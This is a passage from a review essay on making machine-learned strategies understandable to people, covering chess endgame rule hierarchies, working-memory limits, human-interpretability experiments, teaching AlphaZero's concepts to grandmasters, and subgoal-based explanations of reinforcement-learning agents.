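| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven tactics did better than random moves when evaluated with Maia, but all seven did worse than random moves when evaluated with Stockfish. Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play.

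The comparison with random moves may be unfair to the tactics. A tactic can suggest up to three moves, and the score adds their errors, with less weight on the later ones. The random player apparently suggests only one move. Three suggestions, each as bad as an average random move, would score about 2.1 times as much as one, or roughly 700 using Stockfish's evaluations. The fork's score of 676 could therefore come from moves slightly better than random. Even so, this would be a poor result for a tactic that players learn in order to win material.

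This is probably because the rules look only one move ahead. They can detect that a piece would attack two others, but not whether the opponent could capture the attacking piece. Players usually point out a fork only when it gains something. The learned rule finds a fork in almost a third of all positions, so despite its familiar name, it includes many moves that a player would not mention.

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to choose a known tactic in advance. It used Popper, a newer logic-learning program, to look for rules that fitted 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 further positions, the learned strategies were closer to the beginners' moves than random play was, as measured with Stockfish 14. The rules therefore captured something about how beginners play, but random play is a very low standard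 for comparison.

The same paper describes a neural network that writes short programs for an agent in a grid world. The programs use Karel, a simple language for teaching beginners to code. The network matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks, and it tried between 28 and 63 programs per task, while the earlier method tried hundreds or thousands. Every command has a clear meaning because people designed the language, but a reader still has to work out what a series of commands is for.

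The chess rules raise the same question. To show the format, Krishnan and colleagues print a definition of a fork that they wrote themselves from the chess literature, but they print none of the strategies that Popper learned. A strategy learned from moves alone may not match a fork, a pin or anything else in a chess book. Krishnan and Martens acknowledge that they call their tactics interpretable because other researchers have called rules in general interpretable. Both papers leave it to later studies to test whether players can understand the rules and use them to play better.

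## How many parts a person can hold

Van Emden and Vellino thought that dividing an endgame very finely would leave a player with too many subgames to handle, but they gave no limit. Psychologists have measured how many items people can keep in mind for a few seconds, and researchers who study readable programs often use their figures. Those figures come from lists of digits, letters and words, so they apply only loosely to a hierarchy of rules.

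### Seven items, or four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment with results near seven. In one kind, people identified a single stimulus, such as a tone, by number. Listeners never confused two or three tones but often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell six tones apart. Across all the senses tested, the average was about 6.5 categories.

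The other experiments tested immediate memory. People heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits, seven decimal digits, or five words drawn from a set of 1,000. A binary digit carries one bit, a decimal digit 3.3 and each of those words about 10, so the lists contained about 9, 23 and 50 bits. If memory were limited to 23 bits, people would have managed 23 binary digits but only two or three words. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, or familiar units, however much information each one contains.

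People can remember more by grouping items into larger chunks. The sequence 101000100111001110 is too long for most people to repeat, but replacing each group of three with a single digit gives 5, 0, 4, 7, 1, 6. The psychologist Sidney Smith taught such codes to 20 people for five or ten minutes. All of them could then repeat more binary digits than before, but fewer than expected from the number of coded digits they could remember. After long practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits. Miller thought the translation has to be almost automatic, because otherwise a person misses part of the next group while translating the last one.

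A named subgoal such as "double attack" works in much the same way, but someone who has just learned the term still has to think through what it means.

Later research lowered the estimate. The psychologist Nelson Cowan puts the limit at about four chunks. He distinguishes this from the larger figures researchers get when they cannot tell how many chunks a person is holding. For example, someone who repeats seven digits may have stored them as three or four groups. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the lower limit of three to five items appears when experimenters minimise grouping and help from long-term memory. *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, a British Psychological Society report on a November 2024 meeting, still gives the range as three to five.

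Miller never proposed seven as a general law of the mind. He warned against treating the limits on judgement and memory as the same limit, and he ended by saying he suspected that all the sevens were a coincidence.

### Seven tests in a line

Shapiro arrived at a similar number from his work on chess endgames, without citing Miller. He concluded that a person can process a decision tree if it is linear, with at most about seven tests in a single sequence.

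Michie built this conclusion into a programming language, Concept Description Language 1 (CDL-1), which he specified in 1982 and 1983. It was meant to accept only rules that a person could both understand and apply mentally. Bratko wrote a program that generated valid CDL-1 rules and another that ran them, and Muggleton wrote a compiler. In CDL-1, Shapiro's tree for a simple delay to promotion would look roughly like this:

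```
to decide simple_delay
   if mate_threat then yes
   if king_on_a8 then yes
   if king_in_check then yes
   if double_attack then yes
   if hidden_check then yes
   otherwise no
```

The grammar Shapiro prints doesn't allow one long chain of conditions to be nested inside another. The only exception is that when an attribute has several possible values, one further test may follow each value. The grammar allows any number of conditions, so it enforces the linear form but not the limit of seven. It also accepts any name for a test, including a meaningless one.

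Linearity probably matters more than the exact length. A tree of two-valued tests in which every answer leads to another test can contain 127 tests after seven levels. To see why one of them is there, a reader has to recall the answers that led to it. In a linear tree of two-valued tests, only one combination of answers leads to each test, so a person with the rule on paper needs to remember only her place in the list. Someone without paper has to know the tests by heart, but this depends on long-term memory, which Miller's lists did not measure.

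The evidence for a limit of seven is weak. Shapiro kept strictly to it in his main trial, KPa7KR, which shows that trees of up to seven tests can be enough for a hard endgame, but not that an eighth test would have made them unreadable. In his earlier trial, KPK, two of the trees had eight and ten tests. The KPK trees were harder to read, but that could be because their attributes were muddled.

### The arithmetic of depth and width

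If each part of a hierarchy has room for at most $w$ items, and an item can be either a basic test or another part, then $L$ levels have room for at most $w^L$ tests. A hierarchy with $n$ tests therefore needs at least

$$L = \frac{\log n}{\log w}$$

levels, rounded up. For the 36 attributes of KPa7KR and a width of seven, this gives 1.84, so two levels would be enough.

The number of parts follows a different rule. Every part except the top one takes up a place in the part above it, so $T$ parts leave $Tw-(T-1)$ places for tests. The smallest possible number of parts is therefore

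$$T = \frac{n-1}{w-1},$$

again rounded up. The table compares widths of seven and four for 36 tests and for two larger collections. For scale, 2,000 was about the number of rules in the largest expert systems built without learning, and 50,000 is the estimate of a grandmaster's chess patterns.

| Tests | Levels, width 7 | Parts, width 7 | Levels, width 4 | Parts, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
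| 2,000 | 4 | 334 | 6 | 667 |
| 50,000 | 6 | 8,334 | 8 | 16,667 |

At width seven, going from 36 tests to 50,000 only triples the number of levels but multiplies the number of parts by almost 1,400. Someone checking a single case can often ignore most of the parts, but someone approving the whole program must read them all. Keeping each part small does not reduce that work, and it increases the number of parts. A width of four requires about twice as many as a width of seven.

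### Why Shapiro's solution has four levels

Shapiro and his experts used nine trees on four levels for KPa7KR, although six trees on two levels would have been arithmetically possible. The nine trees contain 49 tests, or about five each, so many of them could have held more. Eight of the 49 tests call another tree and the other 41 use an attribute, sometimes one that another tree also uses.

The extra trees and levels come from the way chess players think about the position. The tree for a simple delay has only one attribute of its own, a hidden check, and its other four tests call subproblems. It groups several reasons why White cannot safely promote immediately, though it saves no space.

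The length limit forced one split. The tree for a double attack grew too long, and it would have 11 tests if combined with the tree it now calls. Shapiro found the split very easy to make, because the first tests check whether a double attack is possible and the later ones check whether Black can profit from it.

Shapiro thought the delayed skewer probably belonged under simple delay, but it went at the top level because Kopec, the expert, was happier with it there. Either arrangement would have kept every tree within the limit of seven tests. Filling six trees with attributes in alphabetical order would also have met the limit, but nobody could have given those trees useful names.

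A checker must remember one more unfinished question at each additional level. When she reaches the tree on the fourth level that tests whether a double attack works, three questions are still open: whether there is a double attack, whether promotion is delayed and whether White wins. The current question makes four, which is about Cowan's limit. This comparison is only a rough guide, because she could write the questions down and an experienced player may group them into one.

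How much a person has to check also depends on the answers. If the double attack works, that settles all three open questions, and White does not win. If it fails, the person has to return to the simple-delay tree, test for a hidden check and perhaps then resume the top-level tree. One of the two deepest trees usually gives the answer that ends the process. For example, the tree for whether Black can soon attack a8 gives "yes" in 90 percent of the positions that reach it.

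### How people choose their own subgoals

Researchers have also studied where people divide a task when nobody gives them the parts. *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020) assumes that people make rational use of limited mental resources. Earlier studies had found that people limit how far ahead they plan and stop considering unpromising sequences of actions. A good subgoal can also reduce planning by changing the problem they have to search.

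Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, developed this into a general account, proposing that people choose subgoals that reduce the total computation needed for planning while still letting them do the task well. They analysed 11,117 planning tasks, each represented as a graph (a network of points joined by links). They used this account to justify several simple rules that researchers had already proposed for choosing subgoals, and its predictions differed from those of two rival accounts. They also ran a behavioural study with 806 people and 30 randomly chosen graphs, a larger and more varied set than any earlier study had used.

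Suppose a traveller has three choices at every step and the shortest route takes six steps. To find it by trying everything, she would have to consider $3^6 = 729$ sequences. She could instead plan a route to a landmark and then a second route from there.

| Plan | Steps travelled | Sequences to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | 729 |
| Landmark, small detour | 4 + 4 | 162 |
| Landmark, larger detour | 5 + 5 | 486 |
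| Landmark, very large detour | 6 + 6 | 1,458 |

The first landmark adds two steps and removes more than three quarters of the planning. The last one makes both the journey and the planning longer. The larger detour needs less planning than the direct route, but the small detour is shorter and needs even less. The best plan is therefore either the direct route or the small detour, depending on how much the traveller minds planning compared with walking.

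This resembles a chess player accepting a slower win because its subgoals are easier to find. But the people in these studies were planning for themselves, and a subgoal that makes planning easy is not always easy to explain. A person checking someone else's program also has to work out why the subgoal is there.

### Finding the part that applies

A person can understand every part of a program and still pick the wrong one. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports a similar mistake with lists of words. In two experiments, people memorised lists of different lengths and then tried to recall one randomly chosen word. They made more errors with longer lists, but the wrong answer was usually another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. Oberauer concluded that longer lists harm memory for the temporary links between items and their places,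 but not memory for the items themselves.

By analogy, a player who has just read a list of 20 subgames might remember all 20 goals but mix up which positions each one applies to. Practice should help, because it would store these links in long-term memory, which Oberauer's experiments did not test.

Shapiro's hierarchy avoids much of this difficulty by fixing the order of the trees and starting some of them with a test of whether they are relevant. The tree for White's king on a8 first tests whether the king is there, which settles 98 percent of the positions that reach the tree. The tree for a king in check first tests whether the king is in check, which settles 82 percent. A player can answer both questions at a glance. The first test in the tree for a mate threat settles 99 percent, but it is harder to apply because the player has to look for a square from which the rook could give checkmate.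 These percentages count every legal position equally, so they could differ for positions from real games.

### What a new concept costs the reader

The most direct measurements of how the parts of an explanation affect its readers come from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which reports six experiments with 900 people recruited online. Each participant saw a set of rules describing a fictional alien's food preferences or the medicines that would cure it. For example, a rule might recommend spices to a calm alien. Participants could not rely on what they already knew because the rules were about aliens, and each question involved a new one.

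In each question, participants chose a suitable recommendation, checked one that someone else had made, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the outcome. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how many times conditions recurred, and the number of intermediate concepts, which were combinations of conditions that appeared more than once. In some explanations, they named each concept and defined it on a separate line. In others, they wrote out the whole combination wherever it was needed.

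The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the explanation | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts separately | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

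Adding and naming concepts had statistically significant effects for both recipes and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. The result for length is less clear because, according to the paper's text, it was significant only for recipes, but the printed p-values are much smaller for medicines.

An additional concept therefore added about as much time as five or six additional lines. The six seconds may not apply to every named part of a program, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to use all the concepts. A person checking one chess position can leave many subproblems unopened.

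The delay from naming is more surprising, since Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. They suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people read one long line faster than two short ones. The named versions had three more lines on average, which would add about three seconds at the rate in the table, so extra length probably explains only part of the delay.

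The names also had little chance to be useful in the experiment, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules and participants had no time to become familiar with it. Smith's practice with binary digits suggests that the names would take less effort to use as they became automatic. These results are therefore a better guide to someone's first reading of an explanation than to its value for an expert who uses the same concepts every day.

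None of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed. Only 367 of the 900 remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues expect that people with limited time, such as steel mill operators, would make errors where these participants slowed down.

People made significantly more mistakes when they had to work out the effect of changing a fact than when they only had to apply the rules. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed fact also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A person who can apply a rule to a case may therefore still struggle to say what would have changed the result.

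An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), tested people only on checking a given answer. It found that any increase in complexity made people slower and less satisfied with the explanation.

People can be more satisfied with a longer rule when they judge it without having to use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements from 390 people on how plausible learned rules were, meaning how readily people would accept them as explanations. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people slightly preferred longer ones. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes people make when applying a rule to new cases. A longer rule may seem more convincing because it gives more reasons, but a person also has to check each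 of them.

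## What people learn from machine-made parts

People can find an explanation convincing without learning anything from it. In the 1980s Michie proposed a test that directly measures what people learn. As Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-strong machine learning* (2018), he judged machine learning by how accurately a program predicts and how well people can understand what it has learned. Later definitions tended to keep only accuracy because it was easier to measure.

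### Ultra-strong machine learning

Michie's weak criterion requires only that a program predict better as it receives more data. His strong criterion also requires the program to express what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. His ultra-strong criterion also requires the program to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than people who studied the examples without help.

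Ai and colleagues, who proposed the cognitive window, write this as a subtraction:

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C.$$

$C$ is the average accuracy on new cases of people who briefly studied some examples. $C_{ex}$ is the average for people who studied an explanation drawn from the learned rules. If $C_{ex} - C$ is positive, the explanation helped, and if it is negative, the explanation did harm. The comparison group is essential because most people improve with practice, with or without an explanation.

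### Intermediate concepts without names

When a program invents an intermediate concept, it gives the concept an arbitrary label. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that is given only facts about who is whose mother or father. It can learn "grandparent" by inventing a relation that covers both, which people would call "parent". According to the paper, the lack of a meaningful name makes it hard to see what the relation is for and where else it could be useful.

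In a small trial in 2017, Schmid, Muggleton and colleagues gave people logic programs that defined family relations, and timed their answers to questions about a family tree. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the trial partly supported the idea that intermediate concepts help when they make a program shorter. But meaningful names did not consistently speed up the answers, and encouraging people to think of names for the concepts did not help either. This may be partly because anyone can see from its definition that an unnamed family relation means "parent", whereas a chess player could not recover "delayed skewer" so easily.

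The 2018 study by Muggleton and colleagues was the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning. Participants had to classify cases by a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected. They could not work out the concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition that a program had learned. A human teacher could presumably have written an equally good definition, so the study is evidence that this learned rule was readable, not that machine-made rules have any special value for teaching.

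### A rule that helped and a rule that did harm

The next trials used a game. Ai and colleagues first taught strategies for noughts and crosses to undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers recruited online, and found no consistent effect in any of the three groups. They think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

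The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories, three on each of three islands. Each territory also has one or more resources, such as fish or water. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses, so the same strategy works in both games, but few people are likely to notice.

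A program called MIPlain learned the strategy as a set of rules about pairs. A player has a pair when she holds two places in a winning set and the third is empty. In plain English, the rules for the first player are:

- To win in one move, complete a winning set.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two.

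Participants answered 15 test questions, worked through nine training examples and then answered 15 more questions. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw pictures and short comments that gave the reason. In one example from Ai and colleagues, the comment on the right move is that the player gains two pairs, in water and fish, and the opponent has none. The comment on the wrong move is "Not enough pair(s)".

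The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers with middling scores on the first test. The explanations made no difference to performance on positions that could be won in one move. On positions that could be won in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028). On positions that could be won in three, the group with explanations did worse after the training than before it (p = 0.005).

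The cognitive window is meant to account for this pattern. In symbols, its two conjectures about learning and using a set of rules are:

$$|S| > B \;\Rightarrow\; E_{ex} < 0$$

$$Cog(x) \ge CogP(x) \;\Rightarrow\; E_{ex} \le 0$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of programs a learner must search, and $B$, which comes from the formula $m^n p^{(1+j)n}$, is the largest number a given group can search. $Cog(x)$ is the number of symbols needed to answer question $x$ with the learned rules, and $CogP(x)$ is the number needed with the fewest basic concepts.

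The rule for winning in two shows how the bounds work. MIPlain had four templates for rules, each with up to two conditions, and winning in two uses two basic concepts, making a move and counting pairs. That allows $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ possible rules. Winning in two takes two rules in MIPlain's notation, so the learner searches $32^2 = 1{,}024$ programs. Ai and colleagues estimated that the online workers could grasp two rules at most, so their bound is also 1,024 programs, just large enough for winning in two. Winning in three takes seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possible programs, far more than the bound.

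The rule also takes less effort to apply. Counting one player's pairs takes 13 symbols by Ai and colleagues' method: ten for the board and one each for the test, the player and the number. Counting both players' pairs takes 26. A player without the idea of a pair has to consider every reply the opponent could make, and then find a winning answer to each. Writing down one reply takes 21 symbols, and there are typically four empty places after the player's move, so the replies alone take 84. For wins in one move, the trial found no benefit from the rule, as the window predicts, because the two methods are the same.

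This fit between theory and result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because Ai and colleagues used participants' written answers from the same experiment to work out how many rules people could grasp. The bound therefore describes these results but did not predict them. Failing to find a benefit for wins in one move is also weak evidence that there was none. Because there were three kinds of position, a careful reader might want a p-value below about 0.017 before accepting any one effect, a threshold that the harm meets but the benefit does not.

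The harm is still plausible. Ai and colleagues attribute it to people learning only part of the rule. Someone who remembers to make one pair, but forgets what must be true after the opponent's reply, may play worse than someone who just looks at the board. A smaller experiment with students in Bamberg could not settle the question because it compared seven students who had explanations with two who did not.

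### Teaching the parts before the whole

If a rule is too large to learn at once, a teacher can start with its subgoals. Ai and colleagues tested this with their sorting task. They expected that knowing how to merge would make sorting easier for people, as it does for the program. With merging, the program builds three rules from a stock of eight concepts. Without it, the program builds five rules from six concepts. A rough measure of the search is $8^3 = 512$ with merging and $6^5 = 7,776$ without it. These figures leave out the work of learning to merge, which everyone in the experiment had to do at some point.

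The participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Using fruit kept them from relying on the familiar order of numbers. They learned two tasks, which were merging two rows that were already in order and sorting six to ten fruits from scratch. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the machine-learned rules, and the others saw only whether their answers were right.

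Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 who scored close to the average on a test of abstract reasoning, about 20 in each of the four groups. They scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. People who had learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task, whichever came first.

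The order of the lessons therefore affected the results, but the machine's explanation of merging did not. Ai and colleagues think merging was already so easy that the explanations could not save much effort. The effect of order may be due to forgetting. Everyone took the sorting test last, so those who learned merging first went straight to it from sorting practice, while the others had the lesson and test on merging in between and may have forgotten more. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of effect is difficult to eliminate.

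Ai and colleagues also compared each person's sequence of weighings with standard sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, seven used something like quicksort at least once in training, and 13 did in the test. Quicksort divides a list around a chosen item and sorts each side separately. Among the 20 who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort in training, and nine did in the test. They take this as a sign that novices had rediscovered how to divide a problem and solve the parts.

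These counts exaggerate the change. The training had four sorting questions and the test had eight, so everyone had twice as many chances to use each method at least once. As a share of all answers, quicksort rose only from 17.5 to 23.8 percent and merge sort from 2.5 to 10 percent. The rise in merge sort is still interesting because the lesson on merging leads towards it, but people who used it scored no better with it than with other methods.

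### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These trials taught novices things that experts already knew. It is harder to learn from a machine that plays better than any person and has no rules to read. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network converts each position into long lists of numbers called activations, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many familiar chess concepts can be recovered from these activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

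They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero searches many lines of play and chooses one. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers this line because some concept is more present in it than in the lines it rejects. They represented the concept as a list of weights, $v$, and looked for the smallest weights that satisfy

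$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations along the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a rejected one. The product is a score for how strongly the concept is present. They reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece. Other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as examples of the concept.

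Most of the candidates were useless or already known, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the final version's move in the example positions, on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

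The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main patterns in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced the concept's weights more closely than the human patterns did. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 passed both filters. However, the novelty score measures only what is rare in human games, and players might know an idea well but seldom have occasion to use it.

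The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each tried puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

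| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two.

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that involves preparing an attack by provoking a small weakness. In one puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to tempt Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. Without that weakness, White would have a losing position. The grandmaster called the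 bishop move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

Another concept, playing for space while behind in material, did not transfer. The 2023 version describes a player who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a similar one afterwards. But the scores may understate what the players learned, since the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

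With so few puzzles, the results are uncertain. If each concept's score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and eight rises, three ties and two falls with this average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be significant, but it is less certain than they report.

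The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the number of players. Schut and colleagues checked that examples of a concept taught a student neural network more than random positions did, but they made no such check with the grandmasters. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions may start to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think top players are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas all the time. A group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown whether this happened. Without one, the study, which Schut and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, shows that top players can learn something from AlphaZero in a short time, but not that they learned these particular concepts.

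### Playing well and checking the rule

Even a perfect result in one of these trials would not show that people could check the system that taught them, because a player can improve without being able to state the rule behind her moves. In the Island Game experiment, Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategy. For wins in two, where the explanations had seemed to help, two of 37 answers from online workers who had seen explanations described the rule well, compared with one of 33 from those who had not. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. The Bamberg students did better, with nine good answers out of 23 after explanations. For wins in three, nobody in any group gave a good description.

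AlphaZero's concepts can't be stated as rules. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as a mixture of tactics, long-term plans and prevention of the opponent's plans, and concede that it is not clear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmasters learned from cases, much as Michie thought apprentices do. That may be the best way to pass on a skill, but it gives a reviewer nothing to inspect. A grandmaster can judge a particular move by analysing the position, but she can't say in which other positions the same concept would lead AlphaZero to a bad move.

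The explanations in the trials of learned rules were also all correct, so the trials could not show whether people would notice a bad one. They might not, since Ai and colleagues cite Stumpf and colleagues (2016), who found that people can rely too heavily on a system's explanations even when the system is wrong. To test checking, researchers would have to put a mistake into one of the subproblems, give people the rules and see whether they found it. Researchers could also compare a structured set of rules with an unstructured one that makes the same mistake. This would test Shapiro's claim for his nine trees much more directly than a test of play.

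A rule may also be checkable even if people scored poorly on it in these trials. Participants studied the material briefly and then worked without it, whereas an engineer reviewing a program can keep the rules in front of her. The seven rules for winning in three moves were too much for people to absorb from a few training examples, but with a pencil and a drawing of the board, many could probably have worked through them and confirmed that they were right.

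The tasks were also far smaller than those for which Michie's group wanted readable programs. The Island Game has nine territories, and the longest list in the sorting study had ten fruits. Shapiro's endgame needed 36 attributes in nine trees, and a player would have to learn most of them before she could use the whole. Even a rule for winning a children's game in three moves can leave people worse off, so teaching a larger hierarchy would probably take many sessions, with practice on each part before the next. None of these trials lasted long enough to test whether that works.

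## Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by subgoals and separate rewards

AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, which maps states to actions and tends to collect a large total reward. In most recent systems, the policy is a neural network, which contains no written goals or plans for a person to read.

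Many agents choose between actions by comparing Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps later adds only $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent corrects its estimate after every step by moving it towards

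$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$.

If overtaking has a Q-value of 31 and slowing down has 24, the agent will overtake, but a person can't tell from the two numbers why overtaking scored higher. Researchers have tried to explain such choices by dividing a policy into stages with subgoals, or by dividing its rewards into kinds. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and distinguishes policies that people can read by design from explanations that researchers produce after training. Subgoals can belong to either group. A subgoal built into an agent can control what the agent does, whereas one that researchers fit after training may only describe the agent's behaviour.

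### Subgoals built into the agent

A hierarchical policy usually has two levels. A high-level policy picks a subgoal, and a low-level policy picks the actions that should reach it. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), the low level receives a reward when the agent reaches the subgoal, and the high level receives one when the subgoal it picked helps to complete the task. Van Emden and Vellino's chess program had a similar structure, but an expert wrote its subgames by hand. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by practice how to reach each subgoal, and it may also have to find the subgoals itself.

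Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give the example of a robot finding its way through a building. An observer can make little sense of the forces at its joints but can easily follow steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and could correct the robot at that level. They add that many hierarchical methods do not produce readable behaviour. Researchers developed these methods mainly to improve performance, and only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works in Saulières's survey focus on making the policy interpretable.

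*Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The program generates pictures of the board at intermediate points in its plan, then further pictures between those, forming a tree of subgoals. A person can look at each picture and judge whether it is a sensible step towards the solution.

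Other learned subgoals are only lists of numbers. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), researchers gave the same low-level policy different subgoals and plotted the actions it favoured. On a task about spreading influence through a network, the policy favoured the best-connected points under one subgoal and a dense local cluster under another. Changing the subgoal changed the actions, which is good evidence that the subgoals affect behaviour. But people had to work out what each subgoal meant from its effects, and the researchers acknowledge that the subgoals are not a human-written vocabulary.

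Controlling an agent through subgoals can rule out the best behaviour if it limits the agent to a fixed set of skills. Klissarov and colleagues describe a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the movements again, but it may be unable to open a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A policy free to choose every movement could open it.

An agent may also not use the structure its designers provide. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a policy that could use 256 landmarks on the way to a goal. If it planned through them, it should have given the most attention (the weight a network places on each input) to the landmark on the shortest route. In two trained versions, that landmark received 1.59 and 1.43 times as much attention as expected by chance. But the landmark nearest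 the goal, regardless of where the agent started, received 2.52 and 1.85 times as much as expected by chance. Routes through the landmark with the most attention averaged 9.0 and 11.8 cells, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one. The policy attended to the area around the goal instead of planning a route through the landmarks. Someone who saw only the design, or only the first pair of figures, would have plausibly but wrongly concluded that it planned through them.

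### Subgoals found afterwards

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2023), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look for subgoals in a policy that has already finished training. They call them strategic states, and find them in three steps:

1. Work out how likely the policy is to take the agent from each state to each other state in one move. Treat $-\log p$ as the length of a link with probability $p$, so that the shortest route between two states is also the most likely one.
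2. Group the states into regions. States that likely routes connect should share a region, and a state that lies on many routes out of a region gets a bonus for belonging to it.
3. In each region, choose the states that lie on the most routes to other regions, with a penalty for choosing states close together.

The simplest example is an 11 × 11 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with the goal in the upper right corner. The method recovers the rooms almost exactly and chooses the doors as strategic states. In the rooms next to the goal's room, it ranks the door leading straight to the goal's room above the other door. A person can sum up the result as "head for the door nearest the goal", which is much easier to remember than a move for every square.

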